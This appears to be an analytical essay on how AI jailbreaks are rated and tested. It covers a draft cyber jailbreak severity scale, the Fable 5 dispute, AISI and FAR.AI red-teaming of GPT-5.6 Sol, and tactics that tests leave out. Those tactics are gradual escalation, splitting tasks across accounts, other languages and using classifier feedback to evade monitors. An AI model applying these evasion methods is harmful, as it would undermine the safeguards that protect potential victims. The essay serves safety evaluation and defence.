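The categories depend on how much a task helps attackers compared with defenders, not only on whether defenders ever do it. Professionals regularly test ways of evading antivirus software, for example, but Anthropic prohibits it because it is so common in real attacks. Anthropic restricts vulnerability finding less because it thinks defenders gain more than attackers from knowing about a flaw. Attackers can build an exploit from a published flaw or from the patch that fixes it, so Anthropic blocks automatic exploit writing separately.

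Finding vulnerabilities falls into two of the categories, depending on how hard the flaw is to find. A classifier can't distinguish them from a request to check a codebase for flaws, since even the user may not know what flaws are there. The classifier can be run on the answer instead, but it then has to assess whether other models could have found the same flaw.

Anthropic handles this uncertainty with a safety margin, meaning that its classifiers also block some requests that are probably harmless. A wider margin lets fewer dangerous requests through but causes more false alarms. Anthropic chose a wider margin for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

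A minor jailbreak stays within this margin or sometimes extends to ambiguous requests, but doesn't unblock the core harmful behaviours. Anthropic places narrow harmful jailbreaks between minor and universal ones. These unblock a specific harmful behaviour, such as writing one kind of malware. Anthropic usually rates their severity as low to moderate because their narrowness limits what the attacker can do.

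Anthropic calls Amazon's technique minor. The vulnerability finding fits that description if other tools could find the same flaws. The exploit fits it less clearly, because Anthropic lists exploit development as high-risk dual use, and a technique that produces an exploit seems to have gone beyond the safety margin. Anthropic can reply that this exploit was ambiguous at worst, since every model it tried could write it. The technique looks more serious when judged by the category of the request than by the uplift from the answer, and Anthropic relied on the uplift.

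### Was this defence in the launch announcement?

Anthropic had said before the dispute that its safeguards wouldn't be perfect, and there is also a theoretical case for this. Resilient Cyber cites a proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards institute NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. But the proof doesn't show how hard such a prompt is to find or what an attacker gains from it, so it is consistent with Amazon's jailbreak being either trivial or very serious.

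The comparison with other tools also has a basis in the announcement, where Anthropic defined uplift as help towards serious harm that someone couldn't have got from other sources, such as search engines. Rival AI models are a natural addition to those sources.

The treatment of narrow (non-universal) jailbreaks changed more. On 12 June, Anthropic said that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to them, that universal jailbreaks would probably appear eventually, and that it had "stated this clearly" at launch. At launch, it had been explicit only about universal jailbreaks. Readers could infer that narrow ones were also possible, because a defence that can't rule out universal jailbreaks can hardly rule out narrow ones.

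Anthropic's stated goal also changed. At launch, it wanted to make "any remaining jailbreaks" slow and costly, although the sentence may refer only to universal jailbreaks. Three days later, it said it had aimed to make jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive. A technique that amounts to asking the model to fix a codebase is not obviously slow or costly, so it fits the second goal better than the first.

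At launch, Anthropic had only partly explained the safety margin. It had said that it tuned the safeguards cautiously and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests, but it hadn't said which requests it meant or that getting one answered would count as minor. It had also said that Opus 4.8 would answer instead of Fable when the classifiers detected a request "related to cybersecurity". A tester who got Fable itself to search for vulnerabilities could therefore reasonably conclude that a safeguard had failed.

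Anthropic's use of the word "jailbreak" wasn't consistent either. When Pliny the Liberator, a well-known jailbreaker, claimed to have broken Fable 5, a spokesperson told SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak must bypass the core safeguards and give meaningful help with a high-risk activity. A minor jailbreak, as Anthropic described it on 30 June, doesn't meet that test.

The defence developed from the launch announcement, but the rule that mattered most in this case came later. Amazon's researchers had no published list that separated ordinary searches for vulnerabilities from forbidden ones, so in that respect Fable 5 launched without an announced threat model.

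### The draft severity scale

Anthropic published the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale together with the four categories and is drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools? | It adds nothing | It does expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences |
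| Breadth | On how many targets, tasks or types of attack does it work? | A single vulnerability | Many different ones |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort does it take to turn the known technique into a working attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | One prompt, or a try or two |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker get hold of the technique? | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is public or very easy to find |

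Capability gain concerns expertise in hacking, while ease of weaponization concerns skill with language models. Capability gain is highest when the model's answers are useful even to expert hackers. It falls if the model mixes a few good answers with many bad ones, because the attacker then needs hacking expertise to tell them apart. A jailbreak that takes a specialist a week of careful prompting is hard to weaponize, but it could still give professional criminals a great deal of help.

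The assessor adds up the four scores and converts the total into a level. If *G* is the capability gain, *B* the breadth, *W* the ease of weaponization and *D* the discoverability, the rule is

$$L_{\text{initial}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } G = 0 \\ \text{level}(G + B + W + D) & \text{if } G > 0 \end{cases}$$

$$L_{\text{final}} \geq L_{\text{initial}}$$

The levels are 0 (none, or "informational"), 1 (low), 2 (medium), 3 (high) and 4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If "several" meant five, a critical jailbreak would be 125 times as serious as a low one. The security company 0DIN claims that eleven techniques already in its catalogue worked on Fable 5 within hours of its launch. Eleven low-severity jailbreaks would matter much less than a single critical one, so the count is a poor measure of danger without severity ratings.

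If a jailbreak has a capability gain of zero, it is not scored on the other three axes, however broad, easy or well known the technique is. Without this rule, a well-known jailbreak that makes a model recite a textbook could score points on those axes.

The rule also makes a lot depend on whether a jailbreak gives no capability gain or a slight one. On Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would presumably score zero for capability gain and stop at CJS‑0. If another assessor found even a slight gain, the other axes would count, and the technique might score high on two of them, since it apparently took little skill and other people could easily think of it. The final level could then depend on whether weaker models really found every one of the flaws.

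The assessor can raise the level given by the summed scores but can't lower it. Anthropic lists three possible reasons for raising it: an output so dangerous that it alone warrants a response, a weakness that will take a long time to fix, and a jailbreak that combines with other unfixed ones to create a materially worse risk. The ban on lowering the level prevents a company from explaining away a total it dislikes, but the company can still choose low scores in the first place.

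The drawback is that the sum can be too high, and assessors can raise a rating but not lower it. Because the scores are added, a public and effortless technique that gives a tiny gain on many tasks may well outrank one that gives experts enormous help with a single target.

A jailbreak can score zero on the discoverability axis if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, and it gets the full score once it is public. Publishing a jailbreak therefore raises its severity rating. That is fair, since more attackers can then use it, but a company can also keep a rating down by keeping testers quiet. That lower rating will be wrong if somebody else has found the same technique independently.

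### The Log4Shell example

Anthropic illustrates capability gain by imagining that someone jailbreaks a model at different times to find Log4Shell, a critical flaw in widely used logging software. The flaw became public in December 2021.

Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model can find Log4Shell in December 2021. The jailbreak therefore gives an attacker something new, so its capability gain is above zero and the other three axes count. If the technique works only on this flaw, it scores zero for breadth, which keeps the total down. The assessor could still raise the final level, because Anthropic gives a novel, hard-to-find critical flaw in widely deployed software as an example of an output that requires a response by itself.

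Now suppose that someone uses a jailbreak to make a present-day model find the same flaw. The model does the same thing as before, but every scanner already detects the flaw, so the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops, and the jailbreak is rated CJS‑0.

This doesn't break the rule against lowering a level, because that rule applies within one assessment, and these are two assessments made at different times. But a CJS level does need a date. A zero means that the attacker didn't need a jailbroken model to find the flaw, not that the flaw is harmless. An attacker can still use Log4Shell against an unpatched server and could do a lot of damage there.

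### Can a developer grade its own model?

Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, compares the CJS scale with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. It argues that a scale owned by the companies whose models it rates will have a credibility problem, and would prefer an outside body such as OWASP to run it. OWASP is already developing a broader system, the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). The newsletter's author discloses that he is a founding member of AIVSS, along with representatives of NIST, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic.

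Anthropic's strongest reply is that a published scale lets other people check its work. An outsider who has the technique can score it and identify any axis the company misjudged, which nobody could do when the argument was about whether a jailbreak was "narrow". Anthropic also accepts reports of cyber jailbreaks through HackerOne and has promised to share its new safeguards with government partners for independent testing.

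This works only if the outsider has the technique. In the June dispute, Anthropic chose which weaker models to include in the comparison, ran it and reported the results. Others could have repeated the comparison if they had the Amazon report and the test prompts. An independent assessor with access to both could have settled the most important question, the size of the capability gain, without publishing the details.

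Resilient Cyber also objects that the scale ignores where a model is deployed. A jailbreak that works on both a shop's assistant and an agent that can change a company's servers gets the same CJS level in both cases, although the company has far more to lose than the shop. Software security had the same problem with CVSS, and the newsletter reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA has replaced CVSS-based repair deadlines with a method that gives more weight to circumstances.

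The objection matters less if developers and governments use the scale to discuss a technique, and operators then consider their own exposure. But Resilient Cyber expects most organisations to skip that second step, as many did with CVSS scores.

### What happens when other models catch up?

Capability gain depends on what else is available to attackers, so a jailbreak of one model becomes less severe when another developer releases a capable model with weak safeguards. In FAR.AI's tests, Grok 4.5 answered a few harmful cyber requests without any jailbreak. If models like that set the baseline, each careless release lowers the official severity of jailbreaks of other models, and attackers end up with much more help than they had a year earlier even though no single jailbreak added much.

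Anthropic's approach is still reasonable for a single developer, because if an attacker can get the same answer from five other models, refusing to give it mainly inconveniences defenders. But a government can act on all six developers at once, so it may want to know how much help attackers can get in total, which the CJS scale doesn't measure.

The baseline should also exclude help that an attacker can get only by jailbreaking another model. Suppose one technique breaks the leading models of five companies, and no model would give the answer without it. If each company could use the other four jailbroken models as its baseline, all five would report a capability gain of zero. Anthropic avoided this mistake in its June statement by saying that other models could find the flaws without a bypass. But its draft scale compares the jailbreak with tools that attackers "already have access to",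 which doesn't clearly exclude other jailbroken models.

0DIN uses a score that handles this case in the opposite way. 0DIN's *Quantifying the Unruly* rates jailbreaks from 0 to 10 with the formula

$$10 \times (0.25\,V + 0.15\,M + 0.3\,S + 0.3\,F)$$

*V* is the share of tested vendors whose models the technique breaks, *M* is the share of tested models it breaks, *S* is the share of forbidden subjects on which it works, and *F* is the average fidelity of the successful answers. A technique that breaks seven of ten models, from three of five vendors, on half of the subjects and with 80% fidelity scores 6.45. If it broke only one of the ten models, it would score 4.55.

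0DIN's formula has no term for what an attacker could do without the jailbreak, so a technique that extracts useless information from every model on the market would get a very high score. But the score does reflect that the whole industry shares the weakness. Using both scales together would be more useful than using either alone.

A developer can move the baseline by releasing another model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, which came out on 1 September, reports a test in which models try to find and exploit flaws in open-source software. With safeguards off, Mythos 5 found at least a crash in 80.0% of trials, and Claude Opus 5, which is generally available, did so in 79.4%. But Opus 5 took full control of a program's execution on only 4 targets, compared with 13 for Mythos 5 and 17 for Mythos 5.1.

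Fable 5.1 now lets all users search source code for vulnerabilities, as Opus 5 does. So the request at the centre of the June dispute no longer needs a jailbreak, less than three months after the government took Fable 5 offline over it. Writing exploits is still not allowed. The test results are consistent with this distinction, since generally available models had caught up at finding flaws but not at exploiting them. But if a more capable Opus model catches up at exploiting them too, Anthropic's own model would cause the scale to count jailbreaks that unlock exploits as harmless.

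### Can minor jailbreaks add up?

A cyberattack usually takes several steps. The attacker has to find a way in, write an exploit, move through the network, and take or destroy something. An attacker with four narrow jailbreaks, one for each step, can do as much in that attack as someone with a universal jailbreak. If a developer rated the four one at a time, each would look minor, and the developer might leave them all unfixed.

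Anthropic's rules address this in part. The breadth axis gives more weight to techniques that cover several steps, and an assessor may raise a jailbreak's level if it combines with "other open findings". But the assessor can only consider known jailbreaks. If the attacker found two of the four and kept them secret, the two in the developer's queue would still look modest.

It's also unclear how the exception for combinations fits with the rule on zero gain. A jailbreak that gives nothing new by itself is CJS‑0, and the scoring stops. But the same jailbreak might get an attacker past an early check and make a second jailbreak possible. Anthropic could fix this by stating that the exception also applies to level 0.

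An attacker can also combine models. The Chinese group that misused Claude Code in 2025 divided its operation into small jobs that looked innocent, and such a group could split those jobs among several companies' models. It could use weaker models for the easy steps and a jailbroken Fable only for the step they can't do. A narrow jailbreak would then be enough if it unblocked the right behaviour. That jailbreak should score high on capability gain, but its low breadth would lower the total unless the assessor used the power to raise it.

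Each extra step in an attack gives Anthropic another chance to notice it. Anthropic can look for patterns across many requests in the traffic it keeps, but this helps less when much of the work happens on someone else's model.

### Use of the scale since July

Anthropic says it will use the scale to decide how quickly to respond. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that criminals are using to cripple a power grid, it promises to begin deploying preliminary countermeasures as soon as it confirms their severity. It is also setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. For models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, it has offered the government expanded access before release. Officials could then test the safeguards early, and a disagreement like June's could happen before users depend on the model.

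The scale doesn't seem to have developed much. In late November, Anthropic's post still called it an early draft, and there is little public evidence that other developers use it to rate jailbreaks of their own models. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are helping to write it, but that is a weaker commitment than using it.

Anthropic has started to use the draft scale's vocabulary, reporting in the system card for Fable 5.1 that it has "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak" and linking to the scale. When it launched Fable 5, it said that testers had found no universal jailbreak. The newer claim is easier to compare across models if other companies adopt the scale, but it may also be weaker. Breadth is only one of the scale's four axes, so a universal jailbreak that was secret and hard to use might be rated high rather than critical, in which case the newer claim would still be true.

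## What do real attackers do outside the announced rules?

Someone who wants to misuse an assistant has no reason to follow the rules of a test. OpenAI's biology bounty requires a single prompt in a clean chat, and the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark leaves out multi-turn conversations. A real attacker can keep talking for an hour, open a second account or switch to another company's model. A good result under announced rules may therefore reveal little about how well an assistant would resist real attacks.

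People jailbreak assistants for serious purposes. In their essay for AI Frontiers, Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking so that they can troubleshoot weapons, design explosives and plan attacks. They also mention Russian cybercriminals who have used jailbreaks. These second-hand accounts establish a motive, but they don't include success rates or describe the conversations. Most evidence on how well particular techniques work comes from experiments.

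### Long conversations

Single-turn tests leave out attacks in which the user begins harmlessly and gradually reveals the aim. *Guarding the Guardrails*, in which students attacked a small model mostly in Italian, argues that such tests assume an unrealistic attacker. A filter that looks for harmful content finds little in the early messages. By the time the user asks for something forbidden, the earlier answers have made the request look like a natural next step.

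The students used gradual escalation as their only technique in 36 conversations, and 12 of these (33%) succeeded, compared with 14% of all conversations and 6.4% of those that used no technique. With so few conversations, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 50%, but gradual escalation still seems to have worked on this model.

The experiment doesn't measure how much the extra messages helped, because nobody sent the same requests in a single message. Successful conversations averaged 3.02 messages, only slightly more than the overall average of 2.85. About half of the successes (94 of 185) broke only rules that the organisers had written into the system prompt, such as keeping a word secret. These results may not carry over to a large commercial assistant with separate classifiers.

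A monitor that reads the whole conversation can still miss an attack. When the team tested GPT‑5 as a detector and gave it all the user's messages, it missed 18 of the 91 attacks both with and without the taxonomy.

Long conversations can also help the defender. In its July 2026 *GPT-5.6* system card, which describes how it tested and protected the models, OpenAI argues that serious help with a cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of turns. If every turn needs its own jailbreak, OpenAI expects the attacker's effort to rise exponentially, so it worries more about universal jailbreaks than about those that work on one task.

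Whether the cost really rises exponentially depends on what happens after a block. Suppose an attack takes *n* = 100 turns, and each attempt at a turn has an independent chance *q* = 0.95 of getting through. An attacker who can retry a blocked turn needs *n*/*q*, or about 105, attempts on average. If every block forces her to start again, the average is

$$\frac{1-q^n}{q^n(1-q)} \approx 3{,}360$$

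Only the second cost grows exponentially with the number of turns. OpenAI could come closer to imposing it by closing accounts quickly, but an attacker who had saved her code could continue from another account.

### Tasks split into harmless parts

An evaluator who scores each conversation separately can't detect an attacker who splits a job across several conversations. GTG‑1002, the group behind the 2025 espionage campaign, did this with Claude. The case shows that splitting can be part of a successful operation, but not how often it works.

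The students' attacks provide only a rough comparison. *Guarding the Guardrails* puts splitting a request into pieces in its "cognitive overload" family, which did about as well as the students' attacks overall. But that family also includes other techniques, and the model could see all the pieces in one conversation. A real attacker who spreads the pieces over several accounts hides more.

OpenAI expects people seeking biological or chemical weapons to probe its models persistently for information that also has legitimate uses. It is less concerned about a single answer that gets past one layer of safeguards, because it thinks that an attacker would need repeated help and that refusals and bans would slow them down. It therefore monitors accounts as well as messages. For instance, a pattern of attempts to chain exploits can lead to a review, tighter restrictions or a ban.

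A business that uses OpenAI's programming interface can also attach an identifier to each of its users, so that OpenAI can act against one user without cutting off the others. The identifier is optional, and it doesn't help OpenAI recognise an attacker who has moved part of the job to Claude or Gemini.

A monitor's accuracy can overstate how well it handles split tasks. An attacker splits a task so that no single request is dangerous, and the monitor may correctly let every piece through under its own rules. On a deliberately difficult test set, OpenAI's monitoring system caught 80.6% of high-risk cyber examples and 94.8% of high-risk biology examples. If three dangerous cyber requests each had an independent 80.6% chance of triggering it, all three would get through less than 1% of the time, but this calculation doesn't apply when the requests aren't dangerous individually.

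### Languages other than English

The MLCommons benchmark also excludes cross-language attacks. *Guarding the Guardrails* cites earlier research that found safety filters significantly weaker in "low-resource" languages, for which developers have little training text. The paper found no earlier collection of multi-turn Italian jailbreaks labelled by technique. One earlier collection consists of English jailbreak prompts translated into nine languages, each a single message labelled by the harm sought.

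The student experiment doesn't show how much difference language makes. The students wrote in Italian because the developers had built the model mainly for that language, so it was probably one of the model's stronger ones. They had no matching set of English attacks for comparison. The attack family that includes translation had the lowest success rate of the seven, but it also includes misspellings and codes.

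To measure the effect, a researcher could send an assistant the same requests in both languages and have fluent speakers judge the answers. They would need to judge quality as well as compliance, since a model that writes a language badly may get past its own safeguards but give poor instructions. Until someone does this for a given assistant, a shop with Italian customers can learn little about conversations in Italian from an English-only result.

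### Moving to a less guarded assistant

A test of one assistant counts a refusal as a success for its safeguards, even if the attacker then gets the same help elsewhere. FAR.AI's press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard*, suggests that terrorists "could potentially shop around" for a more helpful model. FAR.AI found large differences between the models whose safeguards it tested, which makes this plausible, but it did not observe attackers switching.

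Attackers who switch to an open model may have to accept a weaker one. In a July 2026 evaluation of cyber capabilities, AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, found that two recent open models, GLM‑5.2 and DeepSeek V4‑Pro, performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Anyone with the necessary skill can retrain an open model to stop refusing, so even perfect safeguards on the best closed models would mainly deny hackers the last few months of progress. That could still be valuable if those months included a major new ability, and it would give defenders time to fix flaws.

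### AISI's tests of GPT‑5.6 Sol

AISI's work on GPT‑5.6 Sol, the most capable of the GPT‑5.6 models, shows what testers can find when a developer gives them much more help than an ordinary attacker gets.

OpenAI designed Sol's cyber safeguards around three catastrophic scenarios: an intrusion into industrial control systems, a flaw in widely used software that a self-spreading program could exploit, and a multibillion-dollar attack on international banking. It also wanted to stop moderately skilled people from attacking many poorly protected targets. Its policy allows cybersecurity education, debugging and human-directed searches for vulnerabilities. It prohibits developing advanced malware and running long automated searches for flaws in other people's live systems.

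Sol has several layers of protection besides its training to refuse. One is a classifier that monitors the model's internal activity as it writes. If it detects signs of a harmful answer, the system pauses the text while a separate check determines whether to block it. Another classifier identifies messages about cybersecurity or biology and passes them to a slower model that applies OpenAI's policy.

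OpenAI's own search for universal jailbreaks used over 700,000 A100-equivalent chip hours, or about 80 years on one chip. OpenAI tested the best jailbreak on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. When blocking was off, Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced its abilities. When the safeguards were on, the attack succeeded on 10.0% of the tasks, and OpenAI's later fixes cut this to zero.

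AISI's testers found universal jailbreaks in the cyber domain in every round described in the system card. Some let Sol carry out long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits. The testers often needed only hours to find one, and the jailbreaks appeared to preserve Sol's performance on public hacking benchmarks. This was a failure under OpenAI's own threat model, which treats universal jailbreaks and long autonomous tasks as the main cyber concern.

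The testers had information that no ordinary attacker gets. They could read the safety monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of the policy, and they saw how the classifiers labelled each attempt. Suppose a disguise has ten features, each of which can be right or wrong, and only one combination gets through. An attacker who learns only whether each message got through needs about 512 attempts on average. If she also learns whether each change was an improvement, she needs at most 11. Real safeguards aren't this simple, but detailed feedback could plausibly cut weeks of guessing to hours.

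OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the jailbreaks that AISI reported before launch. AISI still expected further testing to find similar ones, and OpenAI promised to keep working with the institute. The published account comes from OpenAI, and AISI's blog seems to have no separate post about it. The admission that outside testers broke the safeguards in every round is fairly credible because it is unflattering to OpenAI, but readers can't check how many testers took part or exactly how long they spent.

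AISI had similar success with the previous model. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had identified. OpenAI updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem kept AISI from verifying the final version. The two results don't show whether Sol was harder to break, because "within hours" could mean more or less than six.

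### Why FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks

FAR.AI tested the same model that summer and found no universal jailbreaks in any domain, including cyber. The two organisations simulated different attackers.

| | AISI | FAR.AI |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Testers developed new jailbreaks over several rounds | A program and one expert combined known techniques in 1,500 ways |
| Response to a refusal | Could use it to improve the next attempt | Sent the prepared messages regardless of the answer |
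| Inside information | The monitor's reasoning, policy wording and classifier labels | None |
| Tasks | Included long agent tasks | Single harmful requests, some with prepared follow-ups |

Both results can be true because a safeguard may recognise every fixed combination in FAR.AI's toolkit and still fail against a prompt that an expert has adjusted to get past it. FAR.AI also got access to the model after OpenAI had started fixing the jailbreaks found before launch, so it may have tested stronger safeguards.

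Neither organisation's tests covered a skilled outsider who learns from refusals but has only ordinary access. A criminal group attacking Sol might resemble this attacker more than either set of testers. Its chance of success probably lies somewhere between the two results, zero successes and success in every round, but averaging them can't tell us where. Attackers may also come to need less skill, since in February 2026 AISI introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

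### Pliny the Liberator's claims about Fable 5

Well-known jailbreakers often publish their results without entering anyone's test, so they and the developer may never have agreed on what counts as success. In June 2026, soon after Claude Fable 5 launched, Pliny the Liberator claimed to have jailbroken it. VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*, which draws on SecurityWeek's reporting, describes a combination of several agents, long documents, fictional framing, unusual characters and requests broken into smaller pieces, and announced rules often exclude methods like these.

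Pliny posted answers on cybersecurity and chemistry, along with text he said was Fable's system prompt. Anthropic replied that Fable hadn't written some of the answers, that others contained only general information already available to the public, and that it had found no evidence of anyone bypassing its strongest safeguards to get dangerous content.

The reply about authorship may have come from Opus 4.8, which takes over when Fable's classifiers flag a request, and a user could mistake its answer for a successful jailbreak. VPNCentral doesn't report whether this happened. Anthropic could check its records, but an outsider usually couldn't tell from a screenshot.

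The other disagreement is about how helpful an answer must be for the attack to count as a jailbreak. Pliny seems to have thought it was enough to get the model to discuss a forbidden subject, while Anthropic's stricter test also required meaningful help with a high-risk activity. Both could be right about an answer that Fable's safeguards should have stopped but that only repeated a textbook, because it would reveal a gap in the safeguards without giving an attacker much help.

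The most serious allegation was that Fable had explained how to exploit low-level software flaws. VPNCentral found no independent confirmation of a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic hadn't confirmed that the system prompt was genuine. Axios traced the government's suspension of Fable to a separate report by Amazon, so the suspension doesn't corroborate Pliny's claims, although VPNCentral presents it as the next stage of this dispute. An independent expert would need the full conversations, proof of which model wrote each answer, and a comparison with what is already available from other sources to settle the matter.

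### Does a fair test need to limit the attacker?

Testers who could try anything, as real attackers can, would probably break every assistant given enough time. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reports that AISI found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested. If every product fails a test, customers can't use the results to choose between them, and developers get no credit for improvements. Developers could reasonably stop spending money on a test they could never pass.

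According to the same article, the time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to hours over several generations of models. A test with no time limit would have recorded a failure for every model and missed this improvement.

Suppose testers usually break one assistant in ten minutes and another in ten hours. With a limit of one minute, both assistants pass, and with a limit of 100 hours, both fail. A limit of one hour separates them. If *T* is the time until the first jailbreak, an evaluator can avoid choosing a single limit by reporting the share of attempts that succeed within each time *t*:

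$$F(t) = P(T \le t)$$

An unlimited test measures only the end of this curve, which is close to 1 for both assistants. The curve still depends on the testers' skill and information, so comparing two curves is fair only if the testers had similar help. For instance, AISI's hours with OpenAI's classifier labels aren't comparable with a stranger's hours in the chat window.

The case for limits is strong, but it supports some limits better than others. Real attackers also run out of time, money and accounts, so a test that limits these can be realistic. Almost anyone can send a second message or use a translation tool, so a rule against either makes the test easier to run but no more realistic. Evaluators may still need such rules to give every assistant the same test, as long as they don't present the result as resistance to jailbreaks in general.

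### When is an exclusion justified?

A developer has a good reason to exclude an attack if another safeguard deals with it. Anthropic's cyber classifiers, for example, leave out some kinds of fraud that separate classifiers cover. But somebody has to test the other safeguard, or the developer can assign every difficult attack to a safeguard that nobody examines.

Small harm is also a good reason to give an attack lower priority, as OpenAI does with narrow cyber jailbreaks. This is reasonable for an intrusion that takes hundreds of steps, but the shop couldn't use the same argument, because a single answer can reveal a customer's address.

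Evaluators also exclude attacks that take too many resources to test, as FAR.AI did with adaptive attacks. FAR.AI discloses this, but a developer who quoted the result without the caveat would be using the exclusion to make its own safeguards look better.

One way to judge a developer's decision to exclude an attack from its results is by how it responds when the attack happens. If the developer rushes out a fix and bans the account, it evidently considers the attack serious and should have a better reason for excluding it than the effect on its score.

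| What the test leaves out | A good reason | When the exclusion is misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Long conversations | Another test covers them | The developer claims general resistance to jailbreaks |
| Tasks split over sessions or accounts | Account monitoring covers them, and someone has tested it | The developer mentions the monitoring but has no evidence that it catches split tasks |
| Other languages | The assistant can't give useful answers in them | The company sells the assistant to people who speak them |
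| Switching to another assistant | The test compares individual products | A government uses the result to estimate the total risk from AI misuse |

The exclusion of other languages is probably the hardest to defend for an assistant that people worldwide can use. Dangerous instructions do as much harm in Italian as in English, and an attacker can translate them with almost no effort.
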